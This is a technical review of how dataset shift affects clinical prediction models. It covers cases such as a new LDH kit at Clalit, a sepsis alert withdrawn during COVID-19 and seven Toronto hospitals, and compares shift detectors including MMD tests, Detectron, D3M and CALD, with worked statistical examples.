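Hospitals rarely change one thing at a time. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) describes a sepsis model whose AUROC on data from Beth Israel Deaconess fell from 0.73 to below 0.60 by the end of 2015. It attributes the drop to the new codes, but the hospital had also acquired several other hospitals in the same period. The new patients could explain some of the drop, and the published figures don't show how much each change contributed.

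### The new LDH kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health-care provider, uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. The model has 48 inputs and predicts admission to hospital within a year. Clalit trained it in 2020 on data from 2018 and 2019, and then monitored the distribution of each input.

In mid-2023 the monitoring system flagged one input, the patient's most recent value of lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. Noori and colleagues report that an investigation traced the shift to a new testing kit, which Clalit had introduced centrally in March 2023. The distribution kept shifting for the next 18 months because the new kit affected a patient's stored result only at their next blood test. A monitor that compared only newly analysed samples could have detected the full difference within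 weeks.

Clalit's team measured the effect by running the model on past data every three months, with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the new kit had shifted predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients and by more than one point for about 1%. These shifts seem mild. Noori and colleagues use the case to argue that small drifts could cause clinically meaningful errors, but they did not report how many patients changed places in the nurses' queue or whether the predictions became less accurate. The new kit would have had a larger effect on a model that relied more on LDH.

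This case resembles the transformations of the form ax + b that Kreuter and colleagues used to imitate differently calibrated blood analysers. The shift is much milder than multiplying a feature by 10 or 1,000, and it spreads through the population as people return for tests. A detector that scores one patient at a time would probably miss it, because an LDH value from the new kit can look ordinary. Clalit found it by comparing a single column across whole populations, a simpler method than any detector in the benchmarks.

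### The sepsis alert of spring 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's clinical AI committee withdrew a sepsis alert supplied by Epic, a vendor of hospital record systems, because it was firing for patients who did not have sepsis. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's patient population, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

Suppose that before the pandemic, 40 of 100 patients with fever and fast breathing had bacterial sepsis. If 150 COVID-19 patients then arrive with the same readings and none has it, the share falls to 40 in 250, or 16%. The inputs have shifted towards feverish patients, and the risk of bacterial sepsis given those inputs has dropped by more than half.

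Withholding a diagnosis from training is the closest simulation of a new disease. But even a detector that recognised COVID-19 patients, as the normalising flow did in Amsterdam, would not have shown whether the alert was wrong about them, whereas staff could see the false alarms themselves.

Not every model performed worse during the pandemic. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* follows a model for blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, from October 2021 to September 2022. The model's AUROC averaged 0.78, within the 0.75 to 0.81 range of earlier validations. The patients included 328 with COVID-19, although the training data had none, and the hospital revised its COVID-19 protocols every month from early 2022.

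*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports the opposite for a model that predicts hospitalisation or death among US veterans. Its performance worsened between 2016 and 2021, most sharply during the pandemic, when the outcome rate, the use of laboratory tests and the mix of patients all changed. A fall in the outcome rate can by itself cause part of such a decline. For example, if a model flags 60% of the patients who will have the outcome and 10% of the rest, a fall in the outcome rate from 10% to 7% lowers the share of correct flags from 40% to 31%. But the veterans' model also flagged a larger share of low-risk patients, which a change in the outcome rate alone would not cause at a fixed risk threshold.

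### Changes in which tests staff order

A change in care protocols can also alter which tests staff order, and therefore what a missing value means. Suppose that 10% of patients die, and that doctors order a lactate test, a marker of poor circulation, for 80% of the patients who will die and 30% of those who will survive. The risk of death is then 23% for patients with a lactate result and 3% for those without. If the hospital makes lactate part of the routine admission panel, every patient has a result. A model that relied on the presence of the test will then predict a risk of about 23% for everyone, even though the patients and their risks have not changed.

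Jeanselme and colleagues use the term clinical presence shift for a change in which measurements staff take and how often. They distinguish the measurements staff could make, X, from those they record, X*. The shift leaves X and its relation to the outcome unchanged. But a model receives X*, so both its input distribution p(x*) and the risk p(y|x*) change, which makes this both a covariate shift and a concept shift. None of the common simulations, including removing features, reproduces it.

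They compared weekday and weekend admissions, a natural version of the shift, using 31,692 MIMIC-III patients and 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours. They trained one model on weekday patients and another on an equal number of weekend patients, then tested both on weekend patients. The transfer loss is the absolute difference between the two models' C-indexes, where the C-index is a version of the AUROC for survival times.

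| Treatment of test timing | Transfer loss (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Predicting the timing and choice of tests alongside survival | 0.011 (0.009) |
| Giving the model missing-value markers and time since the last test | 0.011 (0.009) |
| Ignoring timing | 0.016 (0.012) |
| Giving the model the last results and the number of tests | 0.017 (0.010) |
| GRU-D | 0.020 (0.012) |

Developers sometimes drop information about test timing, hoping the model will transfer better. This experiment does not support that practice, but it cannot rank the methods either. Noise makes absolute differences positive even when two models are equally good, and noise alone would give them an average of about 1.3 times their standard deviation. The losses in the first three rows are about that size, so the true losses may be zero.

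The Bern models provide stronger evidence that test timing can distort the predictions of a model in use. Among patients within eight hours of circulatory failure, Noori and colleagues found that the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last lactate test rose from under 2 hours to over 22. A doctor could mistake the falling risk for an improvement in the patient. The developers had anticipated this problem, but found only a minor effect when they tested for it by resampling old data to even intervals. However, their analysis excluded time points without lactate or blood-pressure measurements, which is where the problem arises.

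The alarms may also change the pattern of testing that the models learned from. After an alarm for circulatory failure, staff ordered a lactate test within four hours in 74% of cases, compared with 60% in control periods for the same patients. The alarm may have prompted the test, or the doctors may have noticed the same deterioration on their own.

The tests doctors order vary between hospitals as well as over time. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects a model's stated uncertainty. Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible outcomes ("survives", "dies", both or neither). It keeps every outcome whose predicted probability is above a threshold, which is chosen using past patients so that the set contains the true outcome for, say, 90% of them. The 90% is an average, so the figure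 may be lower for patients who lack a particular test.

You and colleagues therefore set separate thresholds for patients with and without the measurement whose availability varied most between hospitals. They tested the method on 106,488 patients from 82 eICU hospitals and on six care units in MIMIC-IV, with three prediction models. Compared with a single threshold, separate thresholds brought the worse-off group closer to 90% in all six settings, by a median of 1.9 percentage points.

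The gain mostly disappeared when each eICU hospital was evaluated separately. It was 0.45 points for logistic regression and 0.04 for a neural network, while for XGBoost the separate thresholds did 0.23 points worse, a difference that could be chance. Much of the contrast with the pooled results arises because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the sets contain the true outcome for 95% of a group at one hospital and 85% at another of equal size, the pooled figure is exactly 90%, although both hospitals miss that target by five points. A new hospital therefore cannot rely on a good average over many others.

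You et al. checked coverage for every eligible measurement and found that grouping patients by predicted risk worked better than grouping them by whether one test was missing. With XGBoost on eICU, coverage deviated from 90% by at most 2.0 points for the three risk groups and 11.6 points for the missing-test groups. Good coverage overall and in these checks doesn't guarantee that the sets cover the patients who matter most. With separate thresholds for patients with and without the test, the XGBoost sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients but only 16.1% of those who died. Setting thresholds by both risk and outcome raised the figure for deaths to 90.8%, but the sets then included both survival and death for 63.7% of patients.

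## Seven Toronto hospitals: a detector chosen on synthetic noise, then tried on real changes

A hospital cannot test detectors on changes that have not happened yet, but it can compare them on simulated shifts and install the one that performs best. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) chose a detector for seven Toronto hospitals this way, using synthetic noise and swapped features, then ran it on real changes at those hospitals.

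The cohort covers 143,049 adults, with an average age of 67.8, who spent at least 24 hours on general internal medicine wards between January 2010 and August 2020. This total is probably the number of stays rather than people, because the study's 2023 preprint, *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts*, lists the same total as encounters, broken down by hospital. According to the preprint's table, 10.4% of stays ended in death.

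The prediction model is an LSTM, a recurrent network of the kind tested on the Boston records. It receives daily averages of 91 features, more than half of them laboratory tests, over up to six days. Each day it predicts whether the patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. Subasri and colleagues trained it on data from 2010–2018 and tested it on data from 2019–2020. Its AUROC ranged from 0.87 for patients with infections to 0.75 for a group made up largely of people receiving palliative care. These figures may be slightly too high. The researchers filled gaps with the patient's previous result or, if there was none, a later one, so a blood test from day four could fill in day one, when a model in use would not yet have that result.

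### From a patient's record to a batch test

The detector represents each patient by the model's prediction, then tests whether a batch of new predictions looks like a batch of old ones.

The first step comes from Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They imagine a pneumonia model that flags about 0.1% of patients for months and then, one week in January, flags 5%. The model is the same, so the patients must have changed. If the change is a label shift, the flags also reveal the new rate of disease. Suppose a mortality model flags a share s of the patients who will die and a share r of those who will survive, and that a share π will die. The share of all patients it flags is

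m = sπ + r(1 − π), which gives π = (m − r)/(s − r).

Under label shift, s and r stay fixed. If s = 60% and r = 10%, a hospital where the model flags 15% of patients has a death rate of 10%, and one where it flags 20% has a death rate of 20%. The formula works only if s and r differ, which is true of any model that does better or worse than guessing. Lipton and colleagues proved that under these conditions the distribution of the outputs changes if and only if the outcome rate does. This result does not hold for other kinds of shift, such as a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

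Subasri and colleagues used the outputs only as a summary, not to estimate the death rate. For a yes-or-no outcome, the summary replaces the 91 features at each time step with a single predicted risk.

The second step is a two-sample test, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity between two patients with summaries a and b,

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/σ),

which is 1 when the summaries are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Rabanser and colleagues, whose recipe the Toronto study adapts, set σ to the median distance between all the points. The statistic adds the average similarity within the old group to the average similarity within the new group, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. Take two earlier patients with predicted risks of 5% and 10%, and two new ones with 30% and 40%. The average similarities are 0.989, 0.957 and 0.711, so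 the squared MMD is about 0.52.

A permutation test checks whether 0.52 is large by shuffling the patients between the groups and recalculating. The other two ways of splitting the four patients into pairs give −0.25 and −0.27. The real split gives the most extreme of the three values, so p = 1/3, the smallest value possible with two patients in each group. With several hundred patients, there are enough splits for p to be very small.

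Such a test cannot identify which patients are unusual. Rabanser and colleagues state this limit for their own method, which compares whole distributions and cannot decide whether any given sample is OOD. An alarm is therefore useful to the people who maintain the model but of little use to a doctor at the bedside. However, the test can use differences that make per-patient scores fail. In the 2020 test, the scores failed because elective patients had low uncertainty. That low uncertainty would be evidence of a shift in a batch test, because a difference in either direction counts.

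Compression can hide a shift in the inputs. Rabanser and colleagues concede that it is trivial to construct a shift that leaves the compressed values unchanged, though they suspect such cases are very rare unless someone creates them deliberately. For example, if each patient is summarized by a single predicted risk, a ward that replaced 500 pneumonia patients with 500 heart-failure patients of the same predicted risks would raise no alarm.

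### Choosing the detector

Subasri and colleagues compared four ways of compressing the records: model outputs, principal components, a nonlinear version of principal components, and random projections. They tested the compressed records for shift with MMD, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test or a chi-squared test, and also tried two methods that train a separate model to tell old patients from new ones. They simulated shifts by adding Gaussian noise and swapping features. Model outputs with MMD performed best.

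Noise on many features is easy for a detector of this kind to catch. Suppose the model's log-odds is an equally weighted sum of 91 independent features. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on every feature widens the spread of the log-odds by 12%, and an ideal test needs about 300 patients to detect this with 80% power. If instead a new assay raises one feature by 0.3 standard deviations, the average log-odds moves by only 0.03 standard deviations, and an ideal test needs about 8,000 patients. The seven hospitals together would take around seven months to admit that many. Neither the noise nor the raised feature imitates a change in how often doctors order a test, which happened with two of the three laboratory tests in the study.

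### Results on the clinical changes

For each clinical change, Subasri and colleagues trained a network on 80% of the source patients and fitted the detector on 10,000 of them. They then tested the remaining source patients and the target patients in batches of increasing size. In the table of results, the performance figures for hospital type come from the preprint, and the figure for spring 2020 comes from *CyclOps* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022), an abstract about the monitoring software. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, rises when deaths become more common, even if the model ranks patients no better.

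| Change | Shift detected | Mortality prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Age groups under 65, against all ages | Yes, more strongly the younger the group | No fall in AUROC for ages 45–64 in the preprint |
| Men or women, against both | No | About equal for the two sexes |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute hospitals | Yes | Worse in several comparisons in the preprint |
| Model trained at academic hospitals, used at community hospitals | No | AUROC down 1.1 points, AUPRC down 3.2 |
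| Model trained at community hospitals, used at academic hospitals | Yes | AUROC down 4.0 points, AUPRC down 6.8 |
| High-sensitivity troponin test at two hospitals | No | Not reported |
| Fewer BNP tests at one hospital | Yes | AUROC down 0.12 to 0.26 in three diagnosis groups |
| Fewer D-dimer tests at the same hospital | Yes | AUROC down 0.09 to 0.16 in four diagnosis groups |
| COVID-19 pandemic as a whole | No | See the retraining results below |
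| April 2020 alone | Yes | AUPRC rose during the first wave |

The one-way result for hospital type reflects the models more than the patients. The MMD between two groups is the same whichever comes first, so a test on the raw records would have given the same answer in both directions. Here the summary of the records differs by direction, because one network was trained on academic patients and the other on community patients. The academic training data probably included most kinds of community patient, while the community data included few people with cancer. According to the preprint, cancer accounts for 7% to 8% of deaths at the two community hospitals and 10% to 19% at the five academic ones, and performance dropped most among cancer patients.

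Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. But when the researchers then fine-tuned on growing amounts of community data, performance at the academic hospitals fell steadily.

In the preprint, a shift counts as harmful if the test gives p < 0.05. This definition doesn't measure harm, and with enough patients any real difference will meet it. The group aged 45 to 64 met it even though AUROC did not fall.

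### Sex, troponin and the pandemic

The preprint detected no shift by sex partly because it compared a source group of both sexes with a target group of only one. If the average predicted risk of men and women differs by δ, men differ from the whole cohort by only about δ/2, and a test needs four times as many patients to detect a difference half as large. Even so, the model predicted about equally well for men and women, so an alarm would have served no purpose.

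The result for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is harder to interpret. Two of the hospitals moved to a more sensitive troponin test in February 2015, and the Toronto detector found no shift. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* lists this upgrade as an example of dataset shift. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, people who work with clinical AI commonly reported that models failed after changes of this general kind, which include switching laboratory hardware.

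There are at least three possible reasons. The network may give troponin little weight, in which case the predicted risks barely moved and the silence was correct. The preprint also lists troponin and high-sensitivity troponin as separate features, so the upgrade would have emptied one column and filled another, much like the new item numbers in Boston. And the preprint describes standardising the training, validation and test data separately. If the later analysis kept that step, it would erase a change in calibration before the detector ran. Suppose a new assay reports ax + b in place of x, with a > 0. If the old results have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new ones have mean aμ + b and standard deviation aσ, and standardising gives

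(ax + b − aμ − b)/(aσ) = (x − μ)/σ,

which is exactly the old value. High-sensitivity results usually come in nanograms per litre where older ones came in micrograms, so even a thousandfold change of units would vanish.

Comparing each column separately, which exposed the new LDH kit at Clalit, would probably have flagged the troponin upgrade. That flag would have been warranted only if the model's predictions became worse, which the article does not report.

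The pandemic result shows how the choice of period can hide a shift. If patients in one month differ from earlier patients by 0.3 standard deviations in the detector's summary, and patients in the other five months of the pandemic data do not differ, the average difference over all six months is 0.05. For a sample of 1,000 patients compared with a large reference group, the standard error is about 0.03, so the difference is more than nine standard errors for the single month but only 1.6 for the full period. The age mix also helped hide the change, because the proportions in the four age groups were almost the same among pandemic patients as among earlier ones.

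Subasri and colleagues found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown, using a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time. In the 2022 abstract, the same combination of model outputs and MMD, with a 60-day window, raised alarms from April onwards. The AUPRC rose in the first wave. A rise in deaths could explain both the alarms and the higher AUPRC. In that case, the detector would have correctly detected a change that did not hurt the model by this measure.

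Daily testing also produces false alarms. There are about 540 windows between March 2019 and August 2020, so a threshold of 0.05 would give around 27 alarm days even if nothing changed, and 0.01 would give around five. False alarms would tend to cluster, because neighbouring windows share 13 of their 14 days. An alarm in the month of a lockdown is unlikely to be due to chance, but a hospital could not rule out chance for every cluster. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that hospitals should use tests with proper statistical guarantees.

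### Losses by diagnosis

BNP is a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer is a fragment of dissolving blood clots. The article dates the fall in the number of BNP tests to 2015 and of D-dimer tests to 2018, but its next sentence gives monitoring windows of March 2015 to July 2016 for D-dimer and September 2017 to January 2019 for BNP. One of these sentences must have swapped the two tests, and the losses below could be mislabelled too.

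| Patients' diagnosis | Change | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | BNP and D-dimer | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| Mental and neurodevelopmental | BNP | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Nervous system | BNP | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Cancer | D-dimer | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Circulatory | D-dimer | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| Digestive | D-dimer | −0.16 | −0.21 |

These losses are very large. Fewer BNP tests should matter most for patients with heart disease, but the worst results are for the brain and nervous system. The preprint's feature list does not include BNP, unless it is part of a column named "other". If the final model has the same inputs, the shift the detector found at this hospital must have come mainly from something else that changed at about the same time.

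Small numbers are a more likely explanation for the size of the losses. The article reports the ratio of stays before each change to stays after it. For all patients, the ratio is about 8 or 9 to 1, but for circulatory disease it is 32.5 to 1 for the BNP change and exactly 30 to 1 for the D-dimer change. Many other diagnosis groups have ratios that are whole numbers or simple fractions, as one would expect if only a handful of stays followed the change. An AUROC of 0.8 from 100 stays with 10 deaths has a standard error of about 0.09. Subasri and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.06 for the AUROC losses, but these come from five training runs with different random starting weights and do not include the chance variation in which patients were admitted.

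The comparison between hospital types gives similarly mixed results. When models from community hospitals were applied at academic ones, the AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07 while the AUPRC fell by 0.26. A lower death rate among younger patients at academic hospitals would lower the AUPRC even if the model had not failed.

It makes sense to check diagnosis groups separately, because a hospital-wide average could hide real losses in one of them. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) reverses the order, searching first for a subgroup with an unacceptably large loss and then for the variables that explain it. With groups this small, either order would need months of patient data.

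### Whether the synthetic ranking carried over

The article reports clinical results only for the detector chosen on noise and swapped features. That detector flagged some real changes, but the results don't show that it did so better than the rejected detectors would have. Principal components with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test might have caught the troponin upgrade, or might have raised an alarm over patients' sex. In the intensive-care benchmark, a detector's rank under feature scaling predicted little about its rank on a withheld ethnic group, which is some reason to doubt that the chosen detector would also be the best on real changes.

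The closest thing to a comparison is the preprint, which used the same compression but a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test instead of MMD. It also found no shift by sex and a shift only from community to academic hospitals. The agreement suggests that the choice of test matters little once each patient is reduced to a predicted risk, but it doesn't show whether patients should be reduced this way, which is the larger choice.

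Ranking the detectors on clinical changes would have been harder than ranking them on synthetic noise. Researchers know which batches they added noise to, but the right response to a clinical change depends on what the detector is meant to catch. The troponin upgrade certainly changed something, so the detector that raised no alarm missed a shift, but it may have been right if the aim was to catch a loss of predictive performance. Subasri and colleagues had the outcomes, so they could have scored every candidate by whether its alarms coincided with a real loss of performance. About ten clinical changes would be too few to separate detectors of similar quality, since seven correct answers against five could easily be luck, but they would be enough to identify a detector that did well on noise and failed on real patient data.

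### Retraining after an alarm

Subasri and colleagues also used the alarms to decide when to update the model. They simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020 and compared a model that never changed with models updated at fixed intervals or after an alarm. Updating after alarms worked better than updating on a schedule. The best settings were an alarm threshold of p = 0.01, a test on 1,000 encounters, updates every 120 days and training data from the previous 60 days. Longer training made the network lose what it had learned from earlier patients and overfit the new ones.

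The article reports that the updated model's AUROC during the pandemic was 0.44 higher than the unchanged model's (p = 0.007), which is almost certainly a misprint. Even if the updated model had reached 0.87, the best AUROC the article gives for any diagnosis group, the unchanged model would have scored 0.43, worse than guessing. A drop that large would be hard to reconcile with the absence of an overall shift and the rising AUPRC. A gain of 0.044 would match the other improvements in the study.

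Even a gain of that size would be uncertain. Subasri and colleagues describe no separate period for tuning the window, threshold and batch size, so the chosen settings may be partly overfitted to those 18 months. To show that the alarms themselves helped, one would need to compare the updates they triggered with the same number of updates, on the same amount of data, made at times chosen without regard to drift.

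The 60-day window is also a problem because an alarm in early April 2020 would lead to training on patients from February and March, most of whom came before the first wave. The update would include few of the patients who set off the alarm, so the model could learn from most of them only in a later update.

Subasri and colleagues prefer monitoring without outcomes because deaths become known too late. For this model the delay is modest. The seven hospitals together admitted about 37 patients a day, or some 2,200 stays and 230 deaths in 60 days. With that many stays and deaths, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the network could detect a fall of 0.05 directly, a few weeks after the last of those patients was admitted. A single hospital of average size would need more than a year to collect the same number of deaths.

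## Alarms for harmful shift only

A hospital that would need more than a year to record enough deaths to check its model has good reason to want an alarm that works without outcomes. But the alarms in the Toronto preprint also went off for patients aged 45 to 64, for whom the model's AUROC did not fall. Such alarms measure how unusual the patients are, while the hospital mainly wants to know whether the predictions have become worse. Some researchers conclude that detecting unusual patients is the wrong goal, and since 2022 one line of work has tried to build alarms that respond only to harmful shift.

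### When to set a prediction aside

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes OOD detection from failure prediction, which separates wrong predictions from right ones. Each task has its own optimal rule for rejecting a case.

For OOD detection, suppose a share π of incoming patients comes from the training population, with density p_in(x), and the rest from a new population, with density p_out(x). Flagging everyone at x stops ordinary patients in proportion to π p_in(x), while letting them through misses new patients in proportion to (1 − π) p_out(x). The total number of mistakes is smallest if the detector flags x whenever the density ratio is low:

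p_in(x) / p_out(x) < (1 − π) / π.

For failure prediction, suppose a wrong yes-or-no prediction costs 1 and referring the patient to a doctor costs c. The expected cost of trusting the model is one minus the probability of the likelier outcome, so the best rule refers the patient whenever

max p(y|x) < 1 − c.

The novelty rule and the error rule can pick out different patients, because the first does not depend on the outcome and the second does not depend on the population a patient comes from. Suppose an intensive care unit starts to admit people after a type of planned surgery, and they make up 10% of admissions, so the threshold for the density ratio is 0.11. One of these patients has a 1% risk of death and measurements that are 25 times as common in the new group as in the old one, which gives a ratio of 0.04. The novelty rule flags this patient, although a prediction of survival would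 be right 99 times in 100. A familiar kind of patient with severe pneumonia has a ratio of 30 and a 45% risk of death. The novelty rule does not flag this patient, but with c = 0.2 the error rule refers them, because the likelier outcome has a probability of only 55%.

Zhu and colleagues found that detecting OOD inputs can also conflict in practice with detecting wrong predictions. In their tests on image classifiers, many popular OOD detection methods lowered the model's confidence in ordinary images that it had classified correctly, which made it harder to separate wrong predictions from right ones. They nevertheless argue that a good confidence score should catch both OOD inputs and wrong predictions.

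Neither rule quite fits a model that reports a risk. If the true risk is p and the model predicts q, the expected Brier score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term, which remains even with perfect predictions, is large for the pneumonia patient. A prediction of 45% may be exactly right for that patient and useful to the doctor. The first term measures the model's error, and a hospital needs an alarm when it rises.

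### The case for and against novelty scores

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a detector attached to a classifier measures either how far an input's internal features lie from the training features or how uncertain the classifier is between the known outcomes. In their view, neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

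Their evidence comes mostly from images. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis detector on its features to find dogs. The detection AUROC was 0.537, because training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. In larger networks, even a classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate the two by their features, so no detector that uses those features could either. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, and a developer cannot know in advance which directions to use.

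The same problems can arise in tables, where a mortality network may also discard the columns in which a new group differs. The analogy with images is weaker for harm. An image classifier whose only classes are cat, truck and aeroplane is always wrong about a dog, but a mortality model can be right about an unfamiliar intensive-care patient, because every patient either dies or survives.

Novelty scores are still useful because the error rule needs the true probability p(y|x), and a hospital has only the model's estimate. That estimate is least reliable where training data are scarce. In the 2020 test, for example, the networks often became more certain about a record after the researchers corrupted it. A novelty flag can show that the model's confidence has little support in the data. It does not help when unfamiliar patients look ordinary, as the emergency admissions did in the same test.

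### Why shifts of equal size can do unequal harm

Nguyen and colleagues prove an identity that shows why a measure of novelty cannot also measure harm. Let r(x, y) be the new density divided by the old one, and let e(x, y) be 1 where the model's yes-or-no prediction is wrong and 0 where it is right. The loss of accuracy is then the average over the old population of

(r − 1) e.

Shift affects accuracy only if it changes how often the model is given cases it gets wrong. A detector that compares inputs also responds to changes among the cases the model gets right.

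For example, suppose a model is right for 60% of patients in group A, who make up 20% of admissions, and for 95% of patients in groups B and C, who make up 40% each. Its overall accuracy is 88%. If A's share rises to 30% and B's falls to 30%, accuracy falls to 84.5%. If C's share rises to 50% instead, with the same fall in B's, accuracy stays at 88%. The total variation distance between the old and new input distributions is the same in both cases.

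### Disagreement as a test for harm

Detectron, which dates from 2022, tests whether the known data determine the predictions for the new patients. Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, describes the method in five steps:

- Train the prediction model on labelled data from known patients.
- Collect a small batch of new patients, without outcomes.
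- Train several more classifiers that must agree with the model on the known patients but disagree with it as often as possible on the new batch.
- Repeat the previous step many times with batches of known patients that the model has not seen, and set a threshold that 95% of these runs stay below.
- Raise an alarm if the classifiers disagree on more of the new batch than the threshold allows.

A simple example shows why this can work. Suppose the known patients are aged 18 to 52. One model gives the log-odds of death at age a as −5 + 0.04a, and a second adds the term 0.0015(a − 25)(a − 45). Between 18 and 52, the two predicted risks differ by less than two percentage points, so both models fit data from those ages almost equally well. At 85, one predicts a risk of 17% and the other 88%. A classifier can therefore reverse its prediction for an 85-year-old and still fit the known patients almost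 as well, but it cannot do so for another 40-year-old.

The test measures how far the known data allow a different answer, which is not quite the same as error. The model may happen to extrapolate correctly to age 85, in which case the alarm is false. The result also depends on the kind of classifier. In a toy example from Ginsberg, linear classifiers could not disagree about a nearby or a distant group of new points, quadratic ones could disagree only about the distant group, and more flexible ones could disagree about both. Training must stop early, because a very flexible network eventually learns to disagree with the model on every batch, familiar or not.

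Ginsberg tried Detectron on a public heart disease dataset, training on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and testing on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The distributions of the nine variables looked similar in the two groups, but a simple network's AUROC for predicting heart disease fell from 0.85 to 0.42. An AUROC below 0.5 suggests that the relation between the variables and the disease also changed, as it seemed to for the newborns in the 2020 test.

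Ginsberg's second version of the test compares the entropy of the classifiers' predictions instead of counting disagreements. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it outperformed all the standard tests on the heart data.

### The 2025 monitor

Detectron needs the training data and new rounds of training every time it checks a batch. A hospital that buys a model from another institution may not be allowed to hold the original patients' records. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* removes both requirements with a monitor called D3M.

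D3M learns a probability distribution for the output of the network's last layer, so that it can draw many slightly different sets of predictions for the same patients. For each draw k, it samples a yes-or-no outcome for every patient in a batch of m, and counts how often these differ from the model's main predictions:

disagreement(k) = (number of patients whose sampled outcome differs) / m.

The statistic is the largest disagreement over all draws. Before the model goes into use, the developers calculate it for many batches of known patients and store the values. The hospital then only has to calculate it for each new batch and raise an alarm if it exceeds a high percentile of the stored values.

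The table gives the share of heart disease batches from a different hospital that triggered an alarm. The stated false-alarm rate on familiar data was 10%. Because the model did perform worse, a higher share is better.

| Test | 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on model outputs | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
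| Ensemble | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| MMD with a learned similarity | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Classifier trained to tell old patients from new | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Detectron | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| D3M | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

D3M has the highest detection rate with 10 patients, but its rate is lower with 20, which only noise would explain. The standard deviation of its rate across ten runs is between 0.19 and 0.33. With 50 patients, a classifier that ignores harm does best. When a shift is both large and harmful, a novelty test also gives the right answer, so only benign shifts can show whether a harm-based alarm has an advantage.

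The internal-medicine tests include a benign shift and a harmful one. The researchers used records from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days, as in the Toronto study. For the benign shift, they trained a model on patients admitted before 2018 and monitored it over each later half-year. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the standard detectors did. For the harmful shift, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added increasing shares of patients over 85 to the test set. Performance dropped clearly as that share rose. Every method raised alarms, and D3M was comparable to the best.

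The half-year test is more informative than the age test, because hospitals will face gradual change every year and every needless alarm wastes staff time. However, it covers only one benign shift, which is little evidence. All the methods passed the age test, so it cannot distinguish between them, and its shift is far more extreme than any likely in practice.

Sampling the outcomes also makes D3M respond to how ill the patients are. If the model predicts a 5% risk, a sampled outcome differs from the main prediction about one time in 20, and at a 40% risk it differs two times in five. A tuning parameter called the temperature alters these rates. If the model's risks are accurate, the average disagreement is close to its expected error rate. A rise in disagreement then correctly predicts a loss of accuracy, but it can happen just because sicker patients have less certain outcomes, in which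 case the model is not at fault and retraining would not help.

### CALD and the price of disagreement

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN pose another problem. They are used without training a separate classifier for each dataset, so a monitor has none to imitate. CALD (Nguyen et al., November 2026) adapts the disagreement test to these models and measures how much the disagreement worsens predictions on known patients.

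The model receives its usual table of known patients. CALD also sets aside 128 other known patients, with their outcomes, as an anchor set and takes a batch of 128 new patients without outcomes. It then adjusts only the model's last layers, in 50 small steps, to reduce the sum of two losses. The anchor loss is low when the model gives high probability to the anchor patients' true outcomes. The disagreement loss is low when the model gives high probability to the opposite of what it first predicted for the new batch.

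CALD uses the anchor loss after the 50 steps as its test statistic. If the new patients resemble the known ones, pushing the model to reverse its predictions for them also damages its predictions for the anchor patients, and the anchor loss stays high. If the new patients occupy a separate region, the model can reverse its predictions for them while still predicting correctly for the anchor patients, and the anchor loss falls. CALD repeats the procedure with 50 batches of known patients and raises an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is below the 5th percentile of theirs.

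The gradients show the mechanism. Let g_a be the gradient of the anchor loss, g_e that of the disagreement loss and η the step size. One step changes the anchor loss by approximately

−η (‖g_a‖² + ⟨g_a, g_e⟩).

If ‖g_a‖² is 1 and η is 0.01, a batch of familiar patients whose gradient has an inner product of −0.6 with g_a lowers the anchor loss by 0.004 in one step. A batch whose gradient is unrelated to g_a lowers it by 0.01. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the disagreement loss, detection AUROC fell to exactly 0.5 on all five datasets they tried.

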